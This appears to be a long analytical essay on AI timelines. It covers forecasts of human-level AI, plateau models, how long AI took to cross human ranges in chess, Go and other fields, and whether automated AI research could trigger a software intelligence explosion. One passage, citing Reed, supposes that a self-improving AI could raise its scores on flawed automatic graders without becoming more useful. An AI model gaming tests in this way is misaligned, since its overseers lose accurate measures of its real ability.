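A rough calculation can combine these uncertainties with the dispute over whether human-level AI needs another breakthrough. Suppose it arrives in four years if present methods suffice. If they don't, assume it needs one breakthrough as important as the transformer, followed by two years of development, and that Lindy's law gives the wait for the breakthrough.

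| Chance that present methods suffice | Human-level AI within five years | Median | One chance in ten of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 63% | 4 years | 38 years |
| 25% | 44% | 6.5 years | 60.5 years |

Seriously doubting present methods, rather than being confident in them, adds only two and a half years to the median but makes the unlucky cases about four times as long. The exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, especially those in the last column, because Lindy's law uses nothing that is known about AI. The pattern is more robust. Somebody who thinks human-level AI probably needs another breakthrough can reasonably expect it nearly as soon as an enthusiast does, but should be much less surprised if it takes decades.

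### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has two main questions about AGI, each with nearly 2,000 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Its figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

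| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Plausible in 2028, but mid-2030s still possible |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
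| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test and hard exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Institute's experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The panel's definition is much more demanding than human-level AI as defined here, since a single occupation that proves hard for AI is enough to delay it. But Patel uses an even more demanding definition and still expects AI to meet it about 20 years sooner, so definitions can't explain the whole difference. The panel's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' median would be some way beyond 2050. The institute has noted that its median expert appears to be substantially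 underestimating progress, based on recent benchmark results, which is a reason to give these late dates less weight.

AI Futures, the research group of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, bases its forecasts largely on METR's time horizons. In its April 2026 update, the group estimated that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. The longest horizon METR could measure that spring was about 16 hours. Growing from there to 2,000 hours, a full working year, would take seven doublings, or about two and a half years at the estimated rate. Horizons would then reach a working year in late 2028. The group's first milestone is an AI that could replace all the human programmers at an AI company. That is well short of human-level work in general, and nobody knows how long a time horizon the milestone requires.

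This kind of forecast has the most trouble with plateaus. The model can make each doubling easier or harder than the last, which allows for a gradual slowdown, but it doesn't include a wait of random length for an idea nobody has had. If the trend needs such an idea, the calculation assumes it will arrive as promptly as similar ideas did in the past. That assumption has some support, since reasoning models arrived on time in 2024.

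The Metaculus and panel forecasts can include plateaus, since each forecaster is free to imagine one, but nobody can tell from a published median how many did. Wiblin thinks automated AI research is plausible in 2028 if current trends continue, but he explicitly keeps later dates open for four reasons. One is that AI may lack crucial abilities that current methods can't easily teach, such as learning from few examples or original insight. He says the most optimistic people in the industry expect superintelligence in 2028, while the least optimistic think it is 15 to 25 years away. That is roughly the spread one would expect if some of them are extrapolating a trend and others are waiting for a breakthrough.

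## Would progress pause between human-level and superhuman AI?

Most of these forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive. Superhuman AI might follow within weeks or take decades longer. If algorithms improve in large steps, the interval between the two is hard to predict, because it depends on what level of ability each step reaches.

### A staircase across the human range

The *human range* is the span of performance from a beginner or weak performer to the best human. Suppose it has width $w$ on some scale of capability, each breakthrough raises AI by $s$ on that scale, and the average wait between breakthroughs is $T$ years. If the steps fall at random relative to the human range, the expected number of plateaus inside it is $w/s$, so the expected time AI spends there is

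$$\frac{w}{s} \times T = \frac{wT}{s}.$$

Plateaus don't change the average time needed to cross the range, since smooth progress at the same average speed, $s/T$ a year, would take just as long. But they make that time vary much more. With $w = 1$, $s = 4$ and $T = 8$, smooth progress crosses the range in two years. Stepped progress skips the range three times in four, and otherwise lands inside it and stays for eight years on average.

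The table varies the size of the steps but not the average speed, so the average time in the range is two years in every row. It assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate.

| Size of each step | Average wait | Chance of skipping the range | Average stay if AI lands inside | Chance of staying over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 months | 0% | 2 years | 1% |
| 1 | 2 years | 0% | 2 years | 8% |
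| 2 | 4 years | 50% | 4 years | 14% |
| 4 | 8 years | 75% | 8 years | 13% |
| 10 | 20 years | 90% | 20 years | 8% |

Larger algorithmic steps make a pause of more than five years between human-level and superhuman AI more likely, but only up to a point. If the steps are larger still, AI usually jumps from below human level to superhuman without stopping in between, though the rare pauses that do occur become very long.

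The two-year average applies only before anyone knows where the steps fall. If steps have size 4 and a breakthrough has just taken AI to human level, AI can no longer skip the human-level range, so the expected wait for superhuman AI rises from two years to eight.

This model's biggest omission is scaling, since developers keep adding compute between breakthroughs. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute supplies about 55% of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. So suppose that breakthroughs come exactly every eight years and add 2 units each, while scaling adds another 2 evenly over that time. AI then improves by a quarter of a unit a year even without a breakthrough, so it takes at most four years to cross the range. It skips the range a quarter of the time, takes the full four years another quarter, and takes something in between the remaining half. The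 average crossing time is still two years.

The model also treats capability as a single number and assumes that the waits are equally long at every level, although nearly human-level AI might help researchers end a plateau early. And it assumes that the steps fall at random relative to human ability. If something about how AI learns makes it stall near human level in particular, a pause there is much more likely than the table's figures imply.

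### Learning by imitation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed such a mechanism in an online discussion during the GPT-3 era and called it an *imitation plateau*. AI that learns by imitating people might get close to human level while lacking important ingredients of human intelligence, then stall there until researchers find what is missing.

Her argument uses an idea from learning theory. A learning problem is *realizable* if the learner can represent what it is trying to learn. A program that fits straight lines can learn how Fahrenheit temperatures relate to Celsius ones, because a straight line describes that relation perfectly, but it can't learn the weather, which no straight line describes. Some learning methods do well on realizable problems and badly on all others.

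With enough compute, a human mind becomes realizable for a large network, but the world as a whole does not, since it contains billions of minds and the computer running the network, among other things. People can't represent the whole world either, but they can still reason about it. A network that copies people well enough would therefore produce reasoning that works in the real world, even if its own learning method could never have discovered that reasoning from the world directly. Simulating a brain exactly would still take an enormous amount of compute, so Kosoy has in mind a rougher copy that is good enough in practice.

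More compute makes a copy of a person more accurate, but even the most accurate copy is only as capable as that person. Kosoy allows for some superhuman performance, because developers could run the copy faster than a person thinks, remove some of the random error in human behaviour, or simulate the person on a good day. She doesn't think this is an easy route to superhuman intelligence. Training by imitation doesn't separate the features of a person's reasoning that help to reach the goal from those that are only ways of phrasing it, so the system has to learn both. That could be much harder than reaching the goal.

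In her scenario, human-level AI arrives and automation proceeds at full speed, but AI itself improves little or not at all for a while. The pause ends when somebody finds the missing ingredients, perhaps with help from the AI systems themselves. Superhuman AI could then follow quickly, because one breakthrough would remove the limit on a technology that already had a great deal of compute.

### Ways around the ceiling

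One respondent doubted that the plateau could last, arguing that it would be stable only if the systems could not work faster than humans and remained less effective than very intelligent people. Otherwise, the systems would speed up research, including research on machine learning. On this view, the length of the pause depends on how much spare compute developers have when the first human-level systems appear, and hardly at all on which ingredients of intelligence are missing.

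Spare compute will probably be plentiful. Training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the same amount of compute would let that model produce 30 trillion tokens. If a person's working thoughts amount to 10 tokens a second, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, those tokens equal about 400,000 years of human work. Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, but even a tenth of that output would equal about 40,000 years of work.

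The respondent also saw a way to improve the copies. Text on the internet mostly records people's conclusions and leaves out the slow thinking behind them, so a model has to infer that thinking. Once models were good enough, they could write out the reasoning, and developers could train new models on it. A group of models working for a long time might solve problems that no single model could, and a new model could then learn to produce the group's answers directly.

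Kosoy replied that this last step might fail, because a large group of models may be too complicated for one network to represent. Developers could use a bigger network, but she thought that would be no better than running the original models faster.

She accepted much of the rest, agreeing that the plateau could be rather short and that spare compute was the main factor. She noted that training usually takes far more compute than running a model, so the first human-level imitators would probably work much faster than people. That should make it fairly easy to put them to work on research. But she pointed out that the two explanations overlap. A method that lacks key ingredients may need vastly more compute to become superhuman, so the same data centres would hold less spare compute relative to what that would take.

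Training data could also prolong the pause. Kosoy suggested that copies of an average worker might be enough to automate many jobs, whereas a copy of a good AI researcher would need examples from a much smaller group. The amount of data needed might also grow with how long the system has to think coherently. If so, AI could take over many short tasks well before it could do research that takes months. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly since Kosoy's suggestion, which is evidence against a firm limit of this kind, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

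A more basic objection is that language models predict text rather than exactly imitate people, and predicting text can be much harder than writing it. For example, scientists who write up an experiment only have to report what happened, but a model that predicts the next sentence perfectly has to work out the result from the description of the method. Text prediction therefore has no built-in ceiling at human level. Ordinary training may not take models past that level, however, because a model can reduce its error a great deal by learning style, common facts and typical mistakes before it learns to predict the results of experiments.

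### Training on results

Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results rather than for imitating people. Reasoning models write out their thinking, much as the respondent had suggested, but training reinforces successful attempts even if they are oddly worded. This training gives the model the information that Kosoy said an imitator lacks.

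DeepMind trained two versions of the same kind of network to play Go, one by predicting human experts' moves and the other by playing against itself. The self-play version was worse at predicting expert moves, but it beat the other within a day of training.

Reinforcement learning can only work if some of the model's attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, then 100 tries have a 63% chance of including a success. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is 0.01%, and training on that problem will probably teach it nothing. At first, the method therefore mainly makes a model's best attempts more reliable, which resembles Kosoy's imitation of a person on a good day. Reinforcement learning can go further if each new skill brings harder problems within reach, as happened in Go.

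AI seems to have passed that point in mathematics. Patel reports that an AI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem. If so, it solved a problem that no mathematician it could have imitated had solved, which would be strong evidence against a hard imitation ceiling in fields where a computer can check the answer.

It applies much less to work that is hard to check, such as designing tests, which models did badly for METR. Developers still depend on human examples and ratings for such work. AI could therefore be far better than people at mathematics and programming but remain near or below human level at deciding which projects are worth doing. That would still count as a pause before superhuman AI by the definition used here.

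A method that didn't imitate people at all might avoid this problem. This is one reason Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like successor to language models to become superhuman very soon after it becomes impressive. But people learn most of what they know from other people. A system that learned quickly from books and teachers might slow down once it knew everything they could teach it, even if its learning method had no inherent limit.

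### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI has already passed the best humans in several fields. AI Impacts (2020) collected estimates of how long this took, usually counting from beginner level.

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest anyone has achieved. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play, but took about 49 years to go from there to superhuman, an average of about 42 points a year. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks programs for personal computers on a Swedish rating list. The best program of 1984 scored 1,631, a level that many club players reach, and by 2005 the best program had surpassed every human.

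AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that AI took over 30 years to cross the range of human ability in Go, from some time before 1987 until 2017. For StarCraft, a strategy video game, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports about 21 years, but only up to the level of a strong professional.

Image recognition was much quicker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Computers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, which AlexNet did in 2012, and three more to overtake a trained one. But the human benchmarks are based on very few people. The lower one comes from five people, AI Impacts staff and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. The upper one is the 5.1% error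 rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Nobody competes seriously at labelling pictures, so we don't know how well a human champion would do, and the true human range is probably wider than the one AI crossed in three years.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the same events differently. It treats the 5.1% error as average human performance, counts half that error as superhuman, and puts the time from beginner to superhuman at four years, ending in 2017. It also gives 18 years for limit poker, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes, in which programs went from "better than average" in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. Its figure of 14 years for summarising text is less useful, because the task changes over that period from picking out sentences to writing new ones.

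AI can take years to cross even the top of the human performance range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that software for diagnosing this eye disease from photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to match experts.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
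| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | About 21 years |
| Limit poker | Above average to unbeatable | 18 years |
| Diagnosis of eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained | 3 years |

These times also help to estimate $s/w$, the size of a breakthrough compared with the human range. In image recognition, AlexNet cut the error from the previous year's 26% to 15.3%. In log odds, the scale Erdil and Sevilla used for benchmark records, that step was about 45% of the gap between AI Impacts' two human benchmarks. In Go, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero arrived ten years ahead of the trend, which would be less than a third of the range, since the whole range took over 30 years. In chess, AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, so no single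 step in that period covered more than about a fifth of the range.

So even the most famous breakthroughs in these fields were each too small to take AI across the whole human range. If general AI resembles these fields, $w/s$ is at least two or three, and under the step model AI cannot skip the range. Steps as large as those in the earlier example would require a breakthrough unlike any of these.

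### A narrow range or a wide one?

Yudkowsky thinks general AI won't resemble these cases, because the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between species. Any two people have almost the same brain, whereas mice and chimpanzees have very different numbers of neurons and are separated by much more evolution. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander's August 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, presents this view. If AI matches a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, people tend to expect it to match an average human in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's view, it might match the average human on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

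Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of Go. In September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. He became less sure after reading Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). Grace pointed out that chess programs had taken about four decades to get from beginner to champion, and backgammon programs about two. She said translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The exceptions she knew of were especially easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

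Alexander considered several ways to reconcile the two views. One is that harmful mutations might make people differ a lot, just as breaking random parts of a machine makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design. This explains why people vary, but not why they would vary so much compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

Another possibility is that human brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. She can make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while champions have found a more direct one. Driving is a problem for this theory, because brains evolved to recognise objects and move among them, yet self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have spent years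 between the worst human drivers and the best.

Self-driving cars might also average out to human level because they combine superhuman reflexes with poor judgment about ice and animals. Alexander accepted this explanation but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers gave a reason that seems right, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. They don't hold them in compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win, or in political charm, which it would have lost. The fields with good historical data are therefore those in which computers spent a long time near human level, so the average time they took to cross the human range is too long to represent all tasks.

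Finally, the range of human intelligence might really be wide. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able people 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that climbed this scale steadily would spend three quarters of its time between the least able person and Einstein. As weak support, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He considers that difference about as large as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. But he puts chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which makes the gap to the chimpanzee somewhat larger.

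AI could cross even a wide range of intelligence quickly. Evolution got from an ape-like ancestor to modern humans quickly, so if that distance is enormous, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

Part of this dispute is about units. On one common measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger in points (5 versus 2). For the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, the useful unit is the amount of research and compute needed to cross it, and neither brain size nor evolutionary time measures that.

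By Grace's figures, chess programs gain 30 to 60 rating points each time the hardware doubles in speed, so the 2,082 points from beginner to the best human would take about 35 to 69 doublings. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles 3.3 times a year, and chess programs would go from beginner to the best human in roughly 10 to 21 years instead of 49.

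The crossing would be much faster if AI improved with size as human brains seem to. People with larger brains are, on average, slightly more intelligent. Grace extrapolates from this that doubling the size of a brain would add about two standard deviations of intelligence, or very roughly 300 rating points. About seven doublings would then cover the whole chess range. If training compute has to double each time, this takes two years at the present pace. If training data has to double as well, as the Chinchilla rule implies, compute has to quadruple each time and the crossing takes about four years. Grace calls the steps in this estimate problematic, and one of them uses a figure that its author didn't justify. But the comparison shows that the crossing time depends at least as much on how well a method scales as on how much people differ.

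### Practice and general ability

Chess ratings also reflect both general intelligence and practice. A reader of Grace's article compared practice to *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a broadly trained model further on one task. A champion may be far better than a beginner mainly because of decades of practice. If so, the range of chess ratings shows how much specialised training can achieve, but is weak evidence of how much people differ in the general ability that developers try to build.

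Grace's figures suggest that practice accounts for a large part of the range in human chess ratings. If two standard deviations of intelligence add 300 points, someone four standard deviations above average, about one person in 30,000, gains 600 points from intelligence, which is less than a third of the range. Developers can give every copy of a model the same practice, so perhaps only the part due to intelligence matters for general AI. At the rate chess programs improved, though, gaining 600 points would still have taken about 14 years.

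General ability could also take longer than a single skill to cross the human range, because different skills may enter that range at different times. Suppose an AI system takes five years to cross the human range in each of ten skills, but starts on the last one ten years after the first. It then takes 15 years to go from matching a beginner in any of the skills to beating the best human in all ten. Grace similarly argues that if an AI system combines many narrow skills that each improve gradually, at different times, its general performance shouldn't improve much faster than the skills do. A system that learned all its skills from one source might cross the range faster. Language models do learn many skills at once, but their abilities are still uneven.

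If human-level AI already means AI as good as a competent professional, AI also has less than the full human range left to cover before it matches the best human. A chess grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500, and at 42 points a year, going from there to the best human's 2,882 takes about nine years. In Go, programs went from their first win against a professional to beating Lee Sedol in under six months, because one unusually large improvement came near the top of the human range. Chess had no improvement that large, so its programs went from professional level to the best human's level gradually.

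## Could AI researchers shorten a plateau?

The estimates of the wait so far mostly assume that people do the research. Human-level AI could do AI research itself, and its owners could run a great many copies. A plateau at human level might therefore end much sooner than one below it. How much sooner depends on whether research is limited by the number of researchers or by something that extra copies can't supply.

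### When better software means more researchers

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. They hold hardware fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. Automated researchers would soon far outnumber today's leading human ones. That would speed up progress once, but a *software intelligence explosion* requires progress to keep getting faster as the AI improves its own software.

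For example, suppose one AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this faster pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within eight months of the start, although physical limits would eventually end it.

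Eth and Davidson summarise the difference in one number, $r$. Let $R$ be all the research done so far and $S$ the amount of research that AI can do on the fixed hardware. Then

$$S \propto R^{\,r},$$

so $r$ is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. Its duration therefore changes by a factor of $2^{1/r-1}$, which is below 1 whenever $r$ is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

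| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 10 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.4 months |

Even with $r$ at 0.7, software improves 32-fold in less than a year. So if a plateau ends once software has improved by some ordinary amount, AI researchers could shorten it greatly without causing an explosion.

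### How good are the estimates of r?

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear optimisation, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers.

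These figures are rough. The vision estimate measures effort by the number of people publishing papers, and it covers the compute needed to train a model, not to run one. The chess programs and solvers don't use the methods behind today's AI. Eth and Davidson also get an $r$ of about 4 from textbook algorithms, by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by roughly 7% growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. But the 28% applies only to problems with a billion data points. With Sherry and Thompson's slower rates for smaller problems, $r$ would be about 2 for a million data points and just under 1 for a thousand, so the choice of problem size is enough to change whether this evidence points to an explosion.

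Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements after pre-training and new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and automated researchers might not. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, which seems fair given how inconclusive the data are.

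### If progress comes in jumps

The estimates average over periods that include breakthroughs, but Eth and Davidson stress that their argument relies on ordinary improvements rather than sudden jumps. The average could greatly overstate $r$ on a plateau. Suppose $r$ has averaged 1.4, but breakthroughs supplied half of the doublings. Then $r$ is only 0.7 between breakthroughs, and progress slows down until somebody finds the next big idea. If breakthroughs supplied 72% of the gain, the share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer, $r$ between breakthroughs would be about 0.4, and each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last.

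A ceiling would weaken the feedback more directly. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour or compute. With $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it improves and $C$ for AI capability, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term shows whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The second describes the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the three elasticities are 0.5, 1 and 0.6, the total is 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.1 and progress accelerates. Near a ceiling, a more efficient algorithm adds little capability, so the last elasticity falls. If it falls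 to 0.3, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration stops. AI that has stalled for lack of a new idea is therefore in a poor position to improve itself just by refining existing algorithms.

AI researchers could still look for the missing idea. In the search model described earlier, human researchers double the total number of ideas tried every two years, so the median wait for a new best idea is two years. Suppose AI researchers raise the number of ideas tried per year tenfold and hold it there. The median wait then falls to about 3.5 months, the time the total now takes to double. There is still a one-in-eight chance of waiting more than two years, because the total takes that long to grow eightfold. During the wait, the feedback loop doesn't speed up research, because AI researchers can't do more research than before until their software improves.

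This calculation probably overstates how much AI researchers could shorten a plateau. The model treats every idea as an independent draw, but a thousand copies of one system, trained on the same papers, may keep proposing variations on the same few ideas. They would also need time to test their ideas.

### The compute bottleneck

If only part of the wait depends on researchers' labour, faster labour shortens only that part. Let the wait be $T$ years, let labour account for a share $s$ of it, and let AI make labour $k$ times as fast. The new wait is

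$$T\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right).$$

If labour takes up 60% of an eight-year wait, doing that labour ten times faster cuts the wait to $8 \times (0.4 + 0.06)$, or about 3.7 years. The table shows other cases.

| Speed-up of labour | Labour is 30% of the wait | Labour is 60% | Labour is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.8 years | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 5.8 years | 3.7 years | 1.5 years |
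| 100-fold | 5.6 years | 3.2 years | 0.9 years |

Going from a tenfold to a 100-fold speedup saves less than six months in the middle column. The share matters more than the speed, and outsiders don't know what it is. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research. They list possible bottlenecks, including chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, good data, and human judgment about which projects are promising.

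Experiments could be an especially severe bottleneck at the end of a plateau, because some innovations show their benefits only at large scale. Suppose a laboratory can run either a thousand small experiments a year or ten large ones, and one idea in a hundred is a breakthrough. The laboratory would find about ten breakthroughs a year if small experiments could identify them, but only one every ten years if it needed large ones, however many ideas its AI researchers produced. Eth and Davidson raise a related worry that researchers may have been collecting the easy gains that each new scale of hardware made possible. Those gains would run out if hardware stayed fixed.

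They also offer several replies:

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Developers can often predict a large model from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
- AI researchers with plenty of time could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
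- Research could move towards methods that need little training compute, such as better ways of prompting models or connecting them to tools.

The third reply is strong. If careful thought raised the odds that a large experiment succeeds from one in a hundred to one in ten, the laboratory in the example would find a breakthrough every year instead of every ten years. The second reply is also stronger than it may seem. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper scaling curve in very small models, so a researcher doesn't always need a huge experiment to notice an advantage that grows with scale. But this works only if the new method already beats the old one, or is at least improving faster, at the sizes the researcher can test. Cheaper experiments also help less if the leading models keep growing, since results from a GPT-3-sized model may be a poor guide to one a thousand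 times larger.

A new generation of AI can't start work until its training run ends, and a run may take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months. Davidson estimates that retraining makes the interval between automated AI research and superhuman AI one to three times as long, so retraining is more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

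### Byrnes's case for a very short interval

Steven Byrnes thinks the next breakthrough will make most of these calculations irrelevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different method, closer to how the brain learns, eventually will. He guesses the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between its first impressive results and superintelligence, which might take zero to two years.

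His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, without needing a new version for each. If researchers found an algorithm like this, he thinks it could learn robotics or industrial design on its own, much as a person does, and with far less compute than language models need. He suggests that a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train it to human level.

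Byrnes also argues that most of the hard work on a new method would come before it attracted attention. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, then met the limits of imitation described in the previous section. A method that doesn't imitate can't gain abilities that way, and to attract attention it has to do intellectual work that language models can't. He can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also have stopped the method from getting that far. He compares it with AlphaZero, which needed a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it.

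On this view, AI researchers matter much less than in Forethought's model. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new method only in the way other research tools do. Once it is found, progress would be easy enough to be fast even without AI improving itself. This is an extreme version of the plateau view, with a long wait, a large jump, and hardly any time between human-level and superhuman AI.

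Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment under Byrnes's post. He expects a weaker version of the new method to come first, perhaps combined with language models, so that it joins the existing trend instead of starting a new one. He also expects developers to run it on their largest clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research.

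Greenblatt doubts that a simple idea implies quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took years to develop one. He estimates from the Go programs that an AlphaZero-like system would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman level. If compute quadruples each year, that takes about two and a half to four years. Byrnes expects the first version to use only a small part of an existing data centre, in which case it could be much faster.

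Another commenter pointed out that evolution found the brain's algorithm through small changes that each had to be useful, so partial versions should work too. Somebody else replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but a copy of a finished engine, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes accepts that early versions of the new method will work badly, but claims that the stretch between "impressive" and superintelligent will be short, because a half-finished version will be worse than language models and nobody will care about it. He doesn't think imitation would help the new method. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, he argues, and a module that made her repeat it instead would get in the way of learning. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt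 answered that this comparison supports his own view, since it implies that language models will already do much of people's work, and that the new method will then take a year or two and enormous amounts of compute to beat the best humans.

Greenblatt's argument seems stronger. The brain shows that a powerful and efficient learning algorithm exists, but not how much research separates the first impressive version from a superhuman one. Byrnes presents his figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. In his argument about obstacles, he also assumes that a new method needs every important ability before it can beat language models at anything. But it might beat them at one thing, such as learning on the job, while remaining worse at planning or mathematics. Byrnes could still be right about the interval even if he is wrong about the gaming chip, because existing data centres could run a much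 less efficient version.

### Can a laboratory produce general superintelligence by itself?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that automated research would be enough, even if it went very fast. Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that it can't practise most of the economy's work inside a data centre. The internet contains the actual work of programming, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, no archive records step by step how thousands of people negotiated with rebels or closed an investment deal.

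A laboratory could try to simulate the missing experience, but Reed thinks it couldn't tell whether its simulations were right. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests like this might keep raising its scores without becoming much more useful. In business and politics, some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because people reveal what they want only when somebody offers it to them. Reed concludes that general superintelligence will have to wait for companies to use AI widely and share what it learns.

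The obvious reply is that automated researchers might invent a system that learns a job by doing it, as capable people do, without needing records of the job first. They might then train it in the laboratory and release it. Reed answers that they couldn't judge such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems too strong, because a laboratory can test whether a system learns quickly by giving it unfamiliar games, software tools and scientific instruments. But passing those tests wouldn't prove that the system could run a company, and some lessons, such as how customers respond to a new product, take months to learn.

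Reed's argument therefore applies more to the years after a breakthrough than to the wait for one. AI researchers in a data centre could end the plateau in algorithms fairly soon, but AI could still fall short of superhuman ability in many occupations because it hadn't yet gained experience in them. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar. They separate the narrow capabilities that AI research requires from the broad ones that the economy values, and a strong feedback loop in the narrow capabilities needn't improve the broad ones much.

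### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI could speed itself up without outside help only if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. If these effects compound and the index rises 14 points a year, a year of progress now makes research about 3.3 times as productive, compared with the roughly 7 times required.

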